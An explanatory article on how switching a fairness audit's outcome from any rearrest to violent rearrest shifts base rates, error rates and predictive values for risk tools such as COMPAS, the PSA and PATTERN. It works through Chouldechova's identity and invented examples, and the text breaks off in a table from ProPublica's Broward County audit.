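# Violent and General Recidivism as Prediction Targets: How the Choice of Outcome Changes Fairness Audits of Risk Assessment Tools

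## What risk tools predict and how a fairness audit tests them

A recidivism risk tool estimates how likely a person in the criminal justice system is to be arrested again. An assessor records facts such as the person's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates, gives points for each, and adds up the points. Such forecasts go back to parole studies of the 1920s. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of tools in the hundreds. Companies built some of them, and non-profits and academics built others.

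Judges consult the scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial and, in some places, when sentencing. Prison staff use them to sort inmates, and probation and parole officers use them to decide how closely to supervise someone. One product can serve all of these users. The *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (equivant, 2019) describes software modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections.

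A risk tool's outcome is the recorded event that its developers built it to predict. Some scores predict any rearrest, also known as general recidivism. Others predict only violent rearrest, an arrest for an offence on some list of violent crimes. A fairness audit compares how a score performs for different groups, such as Black and white defendants or men and women. The auditor also has to choose an outcome before counting errors.

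### How points become a score and a label

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple example of a risk tool, used by courts deciding on release before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic funder, developed it in 2013 using about 750,000 cases, according to *The Public Safety Assessment*, a research summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool. The PSA uses nine factors to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new criminal arrest (some courts say "new criminal activity"), and a violence flag, which is either present or absent.

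*Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2020) includes point tables for scoring someone by hand. Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for theft while he has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction. For a new criminal arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction, and these 6 points convert to a score of 4. The violence flag requires 4 points. He gets 1 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction, so he isn't flagged. If police had arrested him for robbery instead, his new-arrest score would still be 4, because that score doesn't count the current charge. The violent charge would, however, add 2 points toward the violence flag, bringing him to 4 and raising the flag.

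COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe. It has one scale for general recidivism and another for violent recidivism, each running from 1 to 10. The general scale is based mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early delinquency. According to the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the violent scale is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work or education. Age strongly affects the violent score. In the guide's example, a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 and has five past arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences scores 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

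Two tools can predict what sounds like the same outcome but differ in whether they count the current offence. Northpointe left it out of the violent scale after finding that it did not help predict violent recidivism in general. In the PSA, a current violent charge adds 2 of the 7 possible points toward the violence flag.

A COMPAS score ranks a person against a reference population called the norm group. Northpointe divides the norm group's raw totals into ten equal parts, and a person's score is the part into which their total falls. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". A 7 on the general scale and a 7 on the violent scale therefore indicate the same rank, but the chance of violent recidivism may be several times smaller than the chance of general recidivism.

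The third tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), covers inmates of the US Federal Bureau of Prisons. Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018. PATTERN has separate general and violent scales for men and women, four in all. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the developers fitted them on 149,269 people released between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, then checked them on 73,701 released in the following two years. Each scale gives a level from minimum to high, and an inmate's final level is the higher of their general and violent levels, so the violent scale can raise someone's level but never lower it. The cutoff between low and medium matters most, since it affects earned time credits and early release to community supervision.

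Risk labels such as "high" depend on thresholds that people choose. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) criticize users for setting these thresholds arbitrarily, for instance by calling anyone under 30% low risk and anyone under 60% medium. The same label can also mean different things in different tools. Bao and colleagues cite a comparison in which the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%. For the PSA, each jurisdiction also draws up a table matching scores to conditions of release (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, *How the PSA Works*).

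### What counts as a rearrest, and as a violent one

Every violent rearrest is also a rearrest. New Mexico Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Definitions* (2023) describes new criminal activity as "including new violent criminal activity". People followed over time therefore fall into three groups: those with no new arrest, those with only non-violent arrests, and those with at least one violent arrest. If an auditor changes the outcome from any rearrest to violent rearrest, the second group no longer counts as having the outcome, even though their scores and conduct are the same. The tool's higher-risk flags for people in that group change from correct predictions to false alarms.

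The definitions differ in detail. The last row of the table lists an audit, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. ProPublica tested both COMPAS scales on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and set off the 2016 dispute over whether the tool is biased against Black defendants.

| | Any rearrest | Violent rearrest | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
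| COMPAS (2012 guide) | New misdemeanor or felony offence | New offence against a person, misdemeanor or felony | Two years (general scale) |
| PSA | Any arrest, including by citation or summons | Arrest for causing or attempting physical injury by force or violence | While on pretrial release |
| PATTERN | Rearrest or return to federal custody, leaving out traffic offences other than drunk or drugged driving | Rearrest for a suspected act of violence | Three years from release |
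| ProPublica's audit | New arrest, leaving out traffic tickets, some ordinance violations and arrests for missing court | Murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery or aggravated assault | Two years |

The entries in the column for any rearrest are fairly uniform. The COMPAS entry says "offence", but Northpointe describes the outcome behind its general scale as any arrest, misdemeanor or felony, within two years of the assessment. PATTERN differs because it counts a return to federal custody even without a new arrest.

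The violent column varies much more. ProPublica took its five crimes, all serious, from the FBI's definition of violent crime. The PSA's definition also includes much less serious offences. Under the *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022), each jurisdiction keeps its own list of offences that fit the common definition, and attempts count too. California's five-page list, CPOC's *Public Safety Assessment Tool (PSA) Violent Offense Flag* (2025), includes murder and robbery, but also simple assault, simple battery, stalking, rioting, brandishing a firearm and intimidating voters. COMPAS itself has more than one violent outcome. The 2012 guide includes misdemeanors, while the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), written for presentence reports in Michigan, describes a "Violent Felony Offense" scale.

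A man arrested for misdemeanor assault after throwing a punch outside a bar counts as a violent recidivist under California's PSA list and the 2012 COMPAS guide, but not in ProPublica's audit. ProPublica therefore tested the violent scale against a narrower set of crimes than the one Northpointe had fitted it to, and some of the false alarms in its audit would be correct predictions by Northpointe's definition. This makes the scale look less accurate than it would if tested against the outcome it was fitted to predict, but it does not by itself explain any difference between racial groups.

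### How far the base rate moves

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. Zeng and colleagues calculated base rates for several outcomes among 33,796 prisoners who were released in 1994 from prisons in 15 US states and followed for three years. In that time, 59.0% were rearrested at least once for any offence, 20.0% for a drug offence, and 19.1% for what they class as general violence, such as robbery and aggravated assault. The rates were much lower for domestic violence (3.5%), sexual violence (3.0%), and murder or manslaughter (0.7%, or fewer than 240 people).

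Zeng and colleagues kept the four violent categories separate, so the 19.1% covers only one of them. Adding all four gives 26.3%, but that sum counts someone arrested for both robbery and sexual assault twice. The share with any violent arrest must lie between the two figures.

Gaps between groups also change with the outcome measured. Women, who made up 6% of the cohort, were almost as likely as the cohort as a whole to have a new arrest (54% against 59%), but a little over half as likely to have one for general violence (11% against 19%). Prisoners released at ages 18 to 24 had 1.7 times the any-arrest rate of those released at 40 or older, and 2.8 times the rate for general violence.

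The prisoners in the 1994 cohort were released more than thirty years ago, so their rearrest rates shouldn't be assumed to hold today. But the gap between arrests for any offense and arrests for violence also appears in newer data. In Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted the PSA along with other reforms, 15% of released defendants had a new arrest before their case ended and 4% had a violent one, according to a 2021 summary by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Both rates are lower than in the 1994 cohort because pretrial release covers a shorter period and defendants are a different population from released prisoners. Any arrest was nearly four times as common as violent arrest in Lucas County, compared with about three times in the 1994 cohort.

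### The measures in an audit

Most audits begin by turning the score into a yes or no. The auditor picks a cut-off, calls everyone above it flagged, and checks who went on to have the outcome. ProPublica, for example, treated a medium or high COMPAS label as a flag. The result is a table with four cells. Here is an invented one for 100 people:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
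| Had the outcome | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not have it | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is 20%. Two of the standard measures are calculated within the rows, which group people by outcome. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who were flagged, 28 out of 80, or 35%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who were rated low risk, 8 out of 20, or 40%.

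Reading down the "flagged" column shows how often a flag is right. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who went on to have the outcome, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. The other 70% is the false discovery share.

Some studies call the false discovery share the "false-positive rate", so readers have to check the denominator of any figure with that name. In the invented table, one meaning gives 35% and the other 70%. In ProPublica's table for the violent COMPAS score, 27.9% of the defendants without a violent rearrest were flagged, while 80% of the flagged defendants had no violent rearrest.

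The likelihood ratio compares the two rows. The tool flagged 60% of the people with the outcome and 35% of those without it, so people with the outcome were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. A ratio of 1 would mean that the flag gave no information about the outcome.

Other measures, such as AUC ("area under the curve"), need no cut-off. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only the ranking within a group, so two groups can have the same AUC and still have very different false positive rates at a cut-off of "medium".

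Calibration asks whether a given score means the same thing for everybody. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) gives the formal condition. Write $Y=1$ if the person reoffends, $S$ for the score and $R$ for the group, here $b$ or $w$. The score is calibrated if, for every value $s$,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R=b) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R=w).$$

If half of the men with a score of 6 are arrested again but only 40% of the women with a 6 are, the condition fails, and the score overpredicts for women relative to men. A score underpredicts for a group when the group's outcome rate is higher than its scores imply. The First Step Act requires a yearly check of this sort for PATTERN, comparing recidivism rates among "similarly classified prisoners" to find unwarranted disparities between demographic groups. The fourth such review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of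 the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), has a section on racial and ethnic neutrality.

All of these measures treat arrests as an accurate record of offending. If arrests track offending more closely in one group than in another, the outcome data are wrong by different amounts for different groups. This error is called label bias, and a tool can pass every test above even when its outcome data have it.

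## The arithmetic of changing the outcome

An auditor who switched from any rearrest to violent rearrest would see nearly every number in the audit change, even if arrest records were perfectly accurate. Much of the change would come from counting fewer people as recidivists.

### How the base rate sets the PPV

A tool that flags 60% of the people who will have the outcome and 30% of the people who won't has a likelihood ratio of 2. At a base rate of 45%, 450 out of 1,000 people have the outcome. The tool flags 270 of them and 165 of the other 550, so 62% of its flags are right. At a base rate of 11%, it flags 66 of the 110 people with the outcome and 267 of the 890 without it, so only 20% of its flags are right. The tool distinguishes the two groups equally well in both cases, but at the lower base rate there are many more people without the outcome whom it can flag by mistake.

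To get the general formula, write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for the share flagged among people with the outcome, and $q$ for the share flagged among people without it (the false positive rate). The flags that turn out right make up $s\pi$ of the whole group and the false alarms make up $q(1-\pi)$, so

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}.$$

The relation is simpler in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Dividing the correct flags by the false alarms gives

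$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{s}{q}.$$

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds of the outcome in the group multiplied by the flag's likelihood ratio, which is 2 here. At a base rate of 45%, the odds of the outcome are 0.82, so the odds that the flag is right are 1.64, a probability of 62%. At a base rate of 11%, the odds rise from 0.12 to 0.25, a probability of 20%.

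The example keeps the likelihood ratio at 2. In practice, the ratio depends on the outcome as well as on the tool and the cut-off, so changing the outcome usually changes the ratio too.

### Why equal PPV and equal error rates conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same counts to show why two reasonable audits can disagree. Write $p$ for a group's base rate. Out of $N$ people, $pN$ have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

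$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two groups, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with a base rate of 30%. The formula gives false positive rates of 40% and 17%. This difference follows from the unequal base rates, and no one can remove it without making the PPVs or the false negative rates unequal. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool's flags are never wrong.

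A developer can therefore choose which measure to leave unequal. Keeping the PPVs and false positive rates equal means a higher false negative rate in the group with the higher base rate. In Chouldechova's COMPAS illustration, the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to accept unequal PPVs, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

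Calibration does not guarantee equal PPV. The 2016 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* treated equal PPV at a cut-off as a consequence of calibration, and the 2017 version corrected this. Suppose that, in both groups, 40% of people with a score of 7 and 80% of those with a 9 have the outcome, and the tool flags everyone with either score. One group's PPV is 60% if its flagged members split evenly between the two scores, while the other's is 50% if three-quarters of its flagged members have a 7.

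A separate proof covers calibration itself. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed that a calibrated score can't also have equal average values in both groups among people with the outcome, and equal average values among people without it, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive this from a short subtraction. If a score is calibrated as a probability, its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Let $m_1$ be the average score among people with the outcome and $m_0$ the average among people without it, and suppose both are the same in groups A and B. Then

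$$p_A - p_B = (p_A - p_B)(m_1 - m_0).$$

If the base rates differ, $m_1 - m_0$ has to be 1, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids part of the conflict by treating the score and the yes-or-no classification as separate outputs. It requires calibration from the score and equal error rates from the classification, and both can hold at once. But Chouldechova's identity still applies to the classification, so if base rates differ between groups and error rates are equal, PPVs will differ.

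### Three ways to measure a gap in base rates

All of these conflicts depend on the gap between the groups' base rates, which an auditor can state in percentage points, as a ratio or as an odds ratio. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are rearrested for any offense, and 12% and 7% are rearrested for a violent offense. Moving from any rearrest to violent rearrest reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 5 and the odds ratio from 2.25 to 1.8, but it raises the ratio of the rates from 1.5 to 1.7. An auditor could therefore report that the gap narrowed or that it widened, depending on the measure.

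James Scanlan, a lawyer who has written about this problem since the 1980s, argues that much of the change in measured disparities is mechanical. In *Race and Mortality Revisited* (2014), he describes a hypothetical test that 20% of one group and 37% of another fail. Lowering the pass mark cuts the failure rates to 5% and 13%. The gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to 8 while the ratio grows from 1.85 to 2.6, although the groups themselves have not changed. He also compares four hypothetical employers whose applicant groups differ by the same amount. The employer that hires 70% of the advantaged group and 51% of the disadvantaged group has the largest percentage-point gap and the smallest odds ratio.

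Scanlan prefers to estimate how far apart the groups' underlying risk distributions are, assuming that each follows a bell curve. This approach is harder to defend for arrests than for test scores, because lowering a pass mark moves a cut-off along one scale, while violent rearrest isn't simply a more extreme amount of rearrest. Someone with ten shoplifting arrests may be less likely to commit an assault than someone with one arrest for fighting. A change in the ratio may therefore be mechanical, or it may reflect a real difference in the kinds of offences for which police arrest each group. Among the prisoners released in 1994, the gap between women and the whole cohort grew on all three measures when the outcome changed from any arrest to general violence.

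How often percentage-point gaps and relative gaps move in the same direction depends on the starting rates. *Measuring health disparities* simulated random increases in disease rates. The two measures moved in the same direction 97% of the time when the starting rates were 20% and 19%, but only half the time when they were 20% and 0.1%.

Whether the odds ratio or the gap in points matters depends on what the auditor wants to equalize. Chouldechova's identity contains the odds $p/(1-p)$, so if two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the ratio of their false positive rates equals the odds ratio of their base rates. For calibration and average scores, the gap in points matters. If the average scores don't have to match exactly, Smola and Smola's subtraction shows that a weighted average of the differences between groups must equal the base-rate gap multiplied by $1-(m_1-m_0)$,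 with $m_1$ and $m_0$ taken from one of the groups. If people in that group with the outcome score 0.2 higher on average than those without it, a 20-point gap in base rates requires a weighted average difference of 16 points, and a 5-point gap requires 4.

Most auditors also don't ask for exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and PPVs that the identity allows when each measure may differ slightly between groups. They found many when the measures could differ by up to 5 percentage points, as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. A 10-point gap in base rates left fewer combinations at 10% and 20% than at 40% and 50%, because the odds ratio between the groups is 2.25 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

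Bell and colleagues found the same pattern in real datasets, none of them about crime. They searched for groups of people that a tool could select while nearly equalizing all three measures. For one Ukrainian exam outcome, with rates of 4% for female and 11% for male students, they found no such selection. For an outcome based on New Yorkers' travel times, with rates between 49% and 69% across racial groups, they found selections covering anywhere from 5% to 55% of people. Because the search used the known outcomes, a developer who has only a defendant's age and record may be unable to find a suitable selection even where one exists.

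### Keeping the score and changing the outcome

An auditor can change only the outcome, keeping the same score and flags, or change the score too, comparing a general score tested on any rearrest with a violence score tested on violent rearrest. Keeping the score isolates the effect of the outcome, because each person's flag stays the same.

In an invented example, a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, it flags 70% of people with a violent rearrest, 60% of those with only nonviolent rearrests, and 30% of those with no rearrest.

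| | Group A: people | Group A: flagged | Group B: people | Group B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent rearrest | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Other rearrest only | 400 | 240 | 200 | 120 |
| No rearrest | 500 | 150 | 700 | 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 1,000 | 400 |

If the outcome is any rearrest, the top two rows count. The tool correctly flags 310 people in A and 190 in B, and its false alarms are the 150 people in A and 210 in B who were flagged but had no rearrest. If the outcome is violent rearrest, only the top row counts, so the flagged people in the middle row, 240 in A and 120 in B, change from correct predictions to false alarms.

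| | A, any rearrest | B, any rearrest | A, violent rearrest | B, violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% | 43% | 37% |
| False negative rate | 38% | 37% | 30% | 30% |
| PPV | 67% | 48% | 15% | 18% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

When the outcome is any rearrest, the groups have the same false positive rate, but PPV (the share of flags that are right) is much higher in group A. When the outcome is violent rearrest, group A's false positive rate is nearly 7 percentage points higher than the other group's, and its PPV is slightly lower.

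The violent base rates are equal, at 10%, so Chouldechova's identity does not force the false positive rates apart here. They differ because of who counts as a negative. Among the 900 people in each group without a violent rearrest, 400 in A but only 200 in B had some other rearrest. The tool flags people with other rearrests 60% of the time, and people with none 30% of the time. Group A's false positive rate is therefore

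$$\frac{400}{900}\times 60\% + \frac{500}{900}\times 30\% = 43\%,$$

and group B's, with weights of 200/900 and 700/900, is 37%. A general score picks up risk of non-violent arrest by design. When violence is the outcome, that part of its success counts as error, and it counts more heavily in the group with more non-violent arrests.

Equal base rates for the chosen outcome therefore do not guarantee equal error rates. Error rates also depend on the mix of people without the outcome, which a table with only two outcomes does not show. An auditor could check this mix by splitting the false positives into people with other rearrests and people with none. In this example, the false positive rates within those classes are identical across groups.

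A score built to predict violence, used in place of the general score, might flag 60% of people with a violent rearrest, 35% of those with only other rearrests and 20% of those with none. On violent rearrest, its false positive rates would be 27% in A and 23% in B, and its PPVs would be 20% and 22%. The gap in false positive rates is half what it was with the general score, because the new score responds less to non-violent risk. The gap would be zero if the score flagged people with only other rearrests at the same rate as people with none.

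An auditor who tested only the general score on any rearrest and the violence score on violent rearrest would see false positive rates go from 30% in both groups to 27% and 23%. Changing the outcome opened a gap of nearly 7 points between the groups, and changing the score closed half of it. To see these two effects separately, the auditor also has to test the general score on violent rearrest.

### How informative a flag would have to be

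The PPVs in the example are low even though violent rearrest is fairly common there, at 10%. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out what a tool would need to do better. Rearranging the odds formula shows that a PPV of at least $\alpha$ requires

$$\text{LR} \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

For a flag to be right half the time, the first fraction is 1, so the likelihood ratio must be at least $(1-\pi)/\pi$. At a base rate of 3%, that is 97/3, or about 32. Pollanen puts the rate of violent felony rearrest before trial at 2% to 5% in most jurisdictions. He estimates the likelihood ratios of current tools at roughly 2 to 6, based partly on COMPAS data. The table applies his formula to those ratios at several base rates.

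| Base rate | LR needed for a PPV of 25% | LR needed for a PPV of 50% | PPV if LR is 2 | PPV if LR is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 3 | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 18% | 40% |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 10% | 24% |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 6% | 16% |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 2% | 6% |

The 25% row is typical of rearrest for any offense, for which Pollanen gives base rates of 20% to 30%. If a tool has a likelihood ratio of 4, its positive predictions would be correct more than half the time at a base rate of 25%, and about one time in nine at a base rate of 3%.

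The formula is ordinary Bayesian arithmetic, as Pollanen acknowledges, and it applies to human judgment as much as to software. Pollanen chose the 50% target by analogy to the "more likely than not" standard in civil law and doesn't argue that courts must apply it. A tool's likelihood ratio also depends on its cut-off. Raising the cut-off will often increase the ratio, but the tool will then flag few people and miss most of those who go on to be violent.

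Recalibrating a score, which means rescaling it so that the stated probabilities match the observed rates, doesn't help. If the new scale keeps people in the same order, matching cut-offs on the old and new scales flag the same people, so $s$, $q$ and their ratio stay the same. Pollanen proves this for any strictly increasing rescaling. Methods that merge neighbouring scores can remove some possible cut-offs, but they don't create better ones.

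*Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* tested OxRec, a risk assessment tool for people leaving prison, and found that the actual risk of violent reoffending was two to three times what the model predicted. Recalibrating the model made its average prediction match the average outcome. At a cut-off of 30% risk, it flagged 74% of those who reoffended violently within a year and 41% of those who didn't, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Its PPV was still 45% because violent reoffending was common in the sample, where the figures imply a base rate of about 31%. At a base rate of 3%, a flag with the same likelihood ratio would have a PPV of about 5%.

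Recalibrating each group separately can correct a score that overpredicts for one group, and can change how people in different groups rank relative to each other. But it doesn't change the order within each group or the trade-offs available there.

### The Surveillance Ceiling

Pollanen's other main theorem concerns groups with the same rate of violence but different amounts of police attention. Members of the more heavily policed group may collect more of the arrests and pending charges that points-based tools count. The best PPV that such a tool can reach is lower for that group, a result Pollanen calls the Surveillance Ceiling.

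He models a record as $k$ yes-or-no markers and has the tool flag anyone with at least some share $\theta$ of them. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Groups A and B have the same base rate of violence.
- Among people who will be violent, each marker is equally common in both groups.
- Among people who won't be violent, each marker is more common in the heavily policed group B than in A ($p_B > p_A$), and $\theta$ is higher than both.
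- Given a person's group and outcome, the markers are independent of one another. Pollanen adds this to keep the mathematics simple.

The tool then flags the same share of violent people in both groups, but more of B's non-violent people. B has the lower likelihood ratio at every cut-off and, since the base rates are equal, the lower PPV. The gap also widens as developers add markers. For large $k$, the ratio of B's false positive rate to A's grows roughly as

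$$e^{k[D(\theta\|p_A)-D(\theta\|p_B)]}, \qquad D(\theta\|p)=\theta\log\frac{\theta}{p}+(1-\theta)\log\frac{1-\theta}{1-p}.$$

$D$ measures how unusual it would be for someone who has each marker with probability $p$ to have a share $\theta$ of them. If a flag requires 70% of the markers, and non-violent people have each marker 15% of the time in A and 35% in B, each marker added to the tool multiplies the ratio by about 1.7.

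An earlier paper, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025), describes the same mechanism in surveillance. In its example, a system checks innocent people against 1,000 indicators, each with a 0.5% chance of a match, and flags anyone with 15 or more matches. The average person has 5 matches, and about 1 in 4,400 people are flagged. Doubling a group's exposure, so that its average is 10 matches, would raise the false alarm rate more than 300-fold, to about 1 in 12.

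Pollanen illustrates the ceiling with ten moderately correlated markers. As before, each marker is present in 15% of non-violent people in group A and 35% in group B. The tool flags 62.4% of violent people in each group, but it flags 1.1% of non-violent people in A and 14.8% in B. At a base rate of 3%, the PPV is 64% in A and 11% in B.

The 64% figure is unrealistic because it requires a likelihood ratio of 56.7 in group A, while Pollanen puts real tools at 2 to 6. If surveillance cut a likelihood ratio from 6 to 3, the PPVs at the same base rate would be 16% and 8%. The relative difference would still be large, but most flags in both groups would be wrong.

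The assumption about violent people is the most questionable, since closer policing should add markers to their records too. Pollanen tests this by setting the frequency of each marker among violent people at 75% in B, compared with 68% in A. The tool then flags about 72% of violent people in B, and the PPV in A drops from six times that in B to about five times. Even if the tool flagged every violent person in B at that cut-off, the likelihood ratio would be only 6.8 and the PPV 17%.

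Whether this is a fair test depends on how the extra policing adds markers. If it adds them more or less at random, each marker missing from a person's record has the same chance of appearing, whether or not the person is violent. Raising the rate among non-violent people from 15% to 35% would then raise it among violent people from 68% to about 76%, close to Pollanen's variant. In that case, the extra markers would be noise and the ceiling would still hold.

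But closer policing could also make records more complete. Suppose the markers reflect real conduct that police in A usually miss. Non-violent people again have each marker 15% of the time in A and 35% in B, while violent people have it 30% of the time in A and 70% in B. With ten independent markers and a cut-off of four in both groups, the likelihood ratio is 7 in A and 2 in B, so the tool still does worse in B. But if B's cut-off is raised to eight, the tool flags 38% of B's violent people, about the same share as in A (35%), and only 0.5% of its non-violent people. B's likelihood ratio is then 79, so its fuller records have made prediction more accurate.

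The theorem is therefore good support for a conditional claim. If extra policing fills records with markers unrelated to violence, it lowers the precision that a points-based tool can reach. If extra policing mainly makes records of real conduct more complete, a shared cut-off still harms the heavily policed group, but a separate cut-off could remove the harm. The arithmetic can't establish which case better describes a given city.

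### Why AUC hides the difference

Validation studies often report AUC and leave out PPV. Unlike PPV, AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. For a yes-or-no flag, it equals the average of the share flagged among people with the outcome and the share not flagged among people without it. In the worked example, group B's AUC is 0.67 for both any rearrest and violent rearrest, but its PPV falls from 48% to 18%. For any rearrest, the two groups' AUCs are almost the same (0.66 and 0.67), but their PPVs differ by 20 percentage points.

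*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* gives a similar example. Two tools can both have an AUC of 0.75 even if one tool's low-risk and high-risk groups reoffend at rates of 5% and 15% and the other's at 10% and 50%. A judge who knew only the AUC couldn't tell whether "high risk" meant a 15% or a 50% rate of reoffending.

AUC can even be higher for the rarer outcome. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* (Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues, 2025) followed 59,676 people in Sweden, of whom 31% were reconvicted and 7% committed a violent offence. The c-index, a version of AUC for data on when events happen, was 0.69 for general reoffending and 0.74 for violent reoffending. The violence model ranked people better, but its flags could still be wrong far more often. A flag for general reoffending with a likelihood ratio of 3 would have a PPV of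 57% at the 31% base rate. At the 7% base rate, a flag for violence would need a likelihood ratio of about 18 to reach the same PPV.

AUC still has uses. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) disputes the criticism that AUC works badly for rare outcomes, and argues that accuracy and several other popular measures are affected more. This is clearly true of accuracy, since at a base rate of 3%, a tool that never flags anyone is right 97% of the time. The paper accepts that AUC estimates become less certain when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

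### Why rare outcomes make group comparisons noisy

That uncertainty affects some measures much more than others. An auditor estimates the false negative rate only from people who had the outcome, and with violent rearrest there may be few of them. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the variance of the estimate in a group of $n$ people as

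$$\frac{1}{n\pi}\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR}).$$

For a group of 1,000 people and a false negative rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about 4 points at a base rate of 50%, 9 points at 10%, and 16 points at 3%, where only 30 people have the outcome. Under Singh and colleagues' sample size formula, an auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two groups would need about 1,300 people in total at a base rate of 50%, and about 22,000 at 3%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that a subgroup with only a few members may give no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the observed gap.

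By contrast, auditors can estimate the false positive rate for a rare outcome quite precisely, because it is calculated among people without the outcome, who are almost everyone in the sample. In the worked example, the gap of nearly 7 points in false positive rates for violent rearrest is about 2.9 times its standard error, so chance alone would rarely produce it. The gap in PPV, 15% against 18%, is smaller than its standard error. An auditor who found these results in real data, with 1,000 people in each group, could report the difference in false positive rates with some confidence, but would have no good evidence that the PPV ranking had reversed.

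## ProPublica's two audits of COMPAS, side by side

ProPublica audited COMPAS in Broward County in 2016. It checked the general scale against any rearrest and the violent scale against violent rearrest, and published the counts, regression tables and data. The audit is still the best-documented case of one auditor testing both outcomes, but it is ten years old and covers one tool in one county.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the news story that accompanied the analysis, included a table of error rates for the general scale only. A separate article on methods gave the matching figures for the violent scale. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

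### How the tests worked

The Broward County sheriff's office began using COMPAS in 2008 to help find defendants it could safely release on bail, hoping to relieve a crowded jail. Staff scored nearly everyone soon after booking, except people charged with murder or another capital crime. Judges saw the scores, although John Hurley, who oversaw most release hearings, told Angwin and colleagues that he hadn't relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

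ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom Broward County had scored before trial. It searched court records for new charges up to April 1, 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. A random check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. ProPublica chose Broward because it is large and its state has strong open-records laws. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the dataset a convenience sample, so the findings may not hold for COMPAS elsewhere.

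ProPublica followed people for two years, not counting time in jail or prison, and treated a medium or high label as a flag. It based this cut-off on a remark in Northpointe's guide that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. The general audit counted any rearrest, even on a charge as minor as driving with an expired license. The violent audit counted only rearrests for offenses on the FBI's short list of serious crimes.

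The general test covered 7,214 people and the violent test 6,454. The error rates, PPVs and likelihood ratios in the table are as published, and the other rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | General scale, any rearrest: Black | General scale, any rearrest: white | Violent scale, violent rearrest: Black | Violent scale, violent rearrest: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 | 3,178 | 2,265 |
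| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% | 13.9% | 9.1% |
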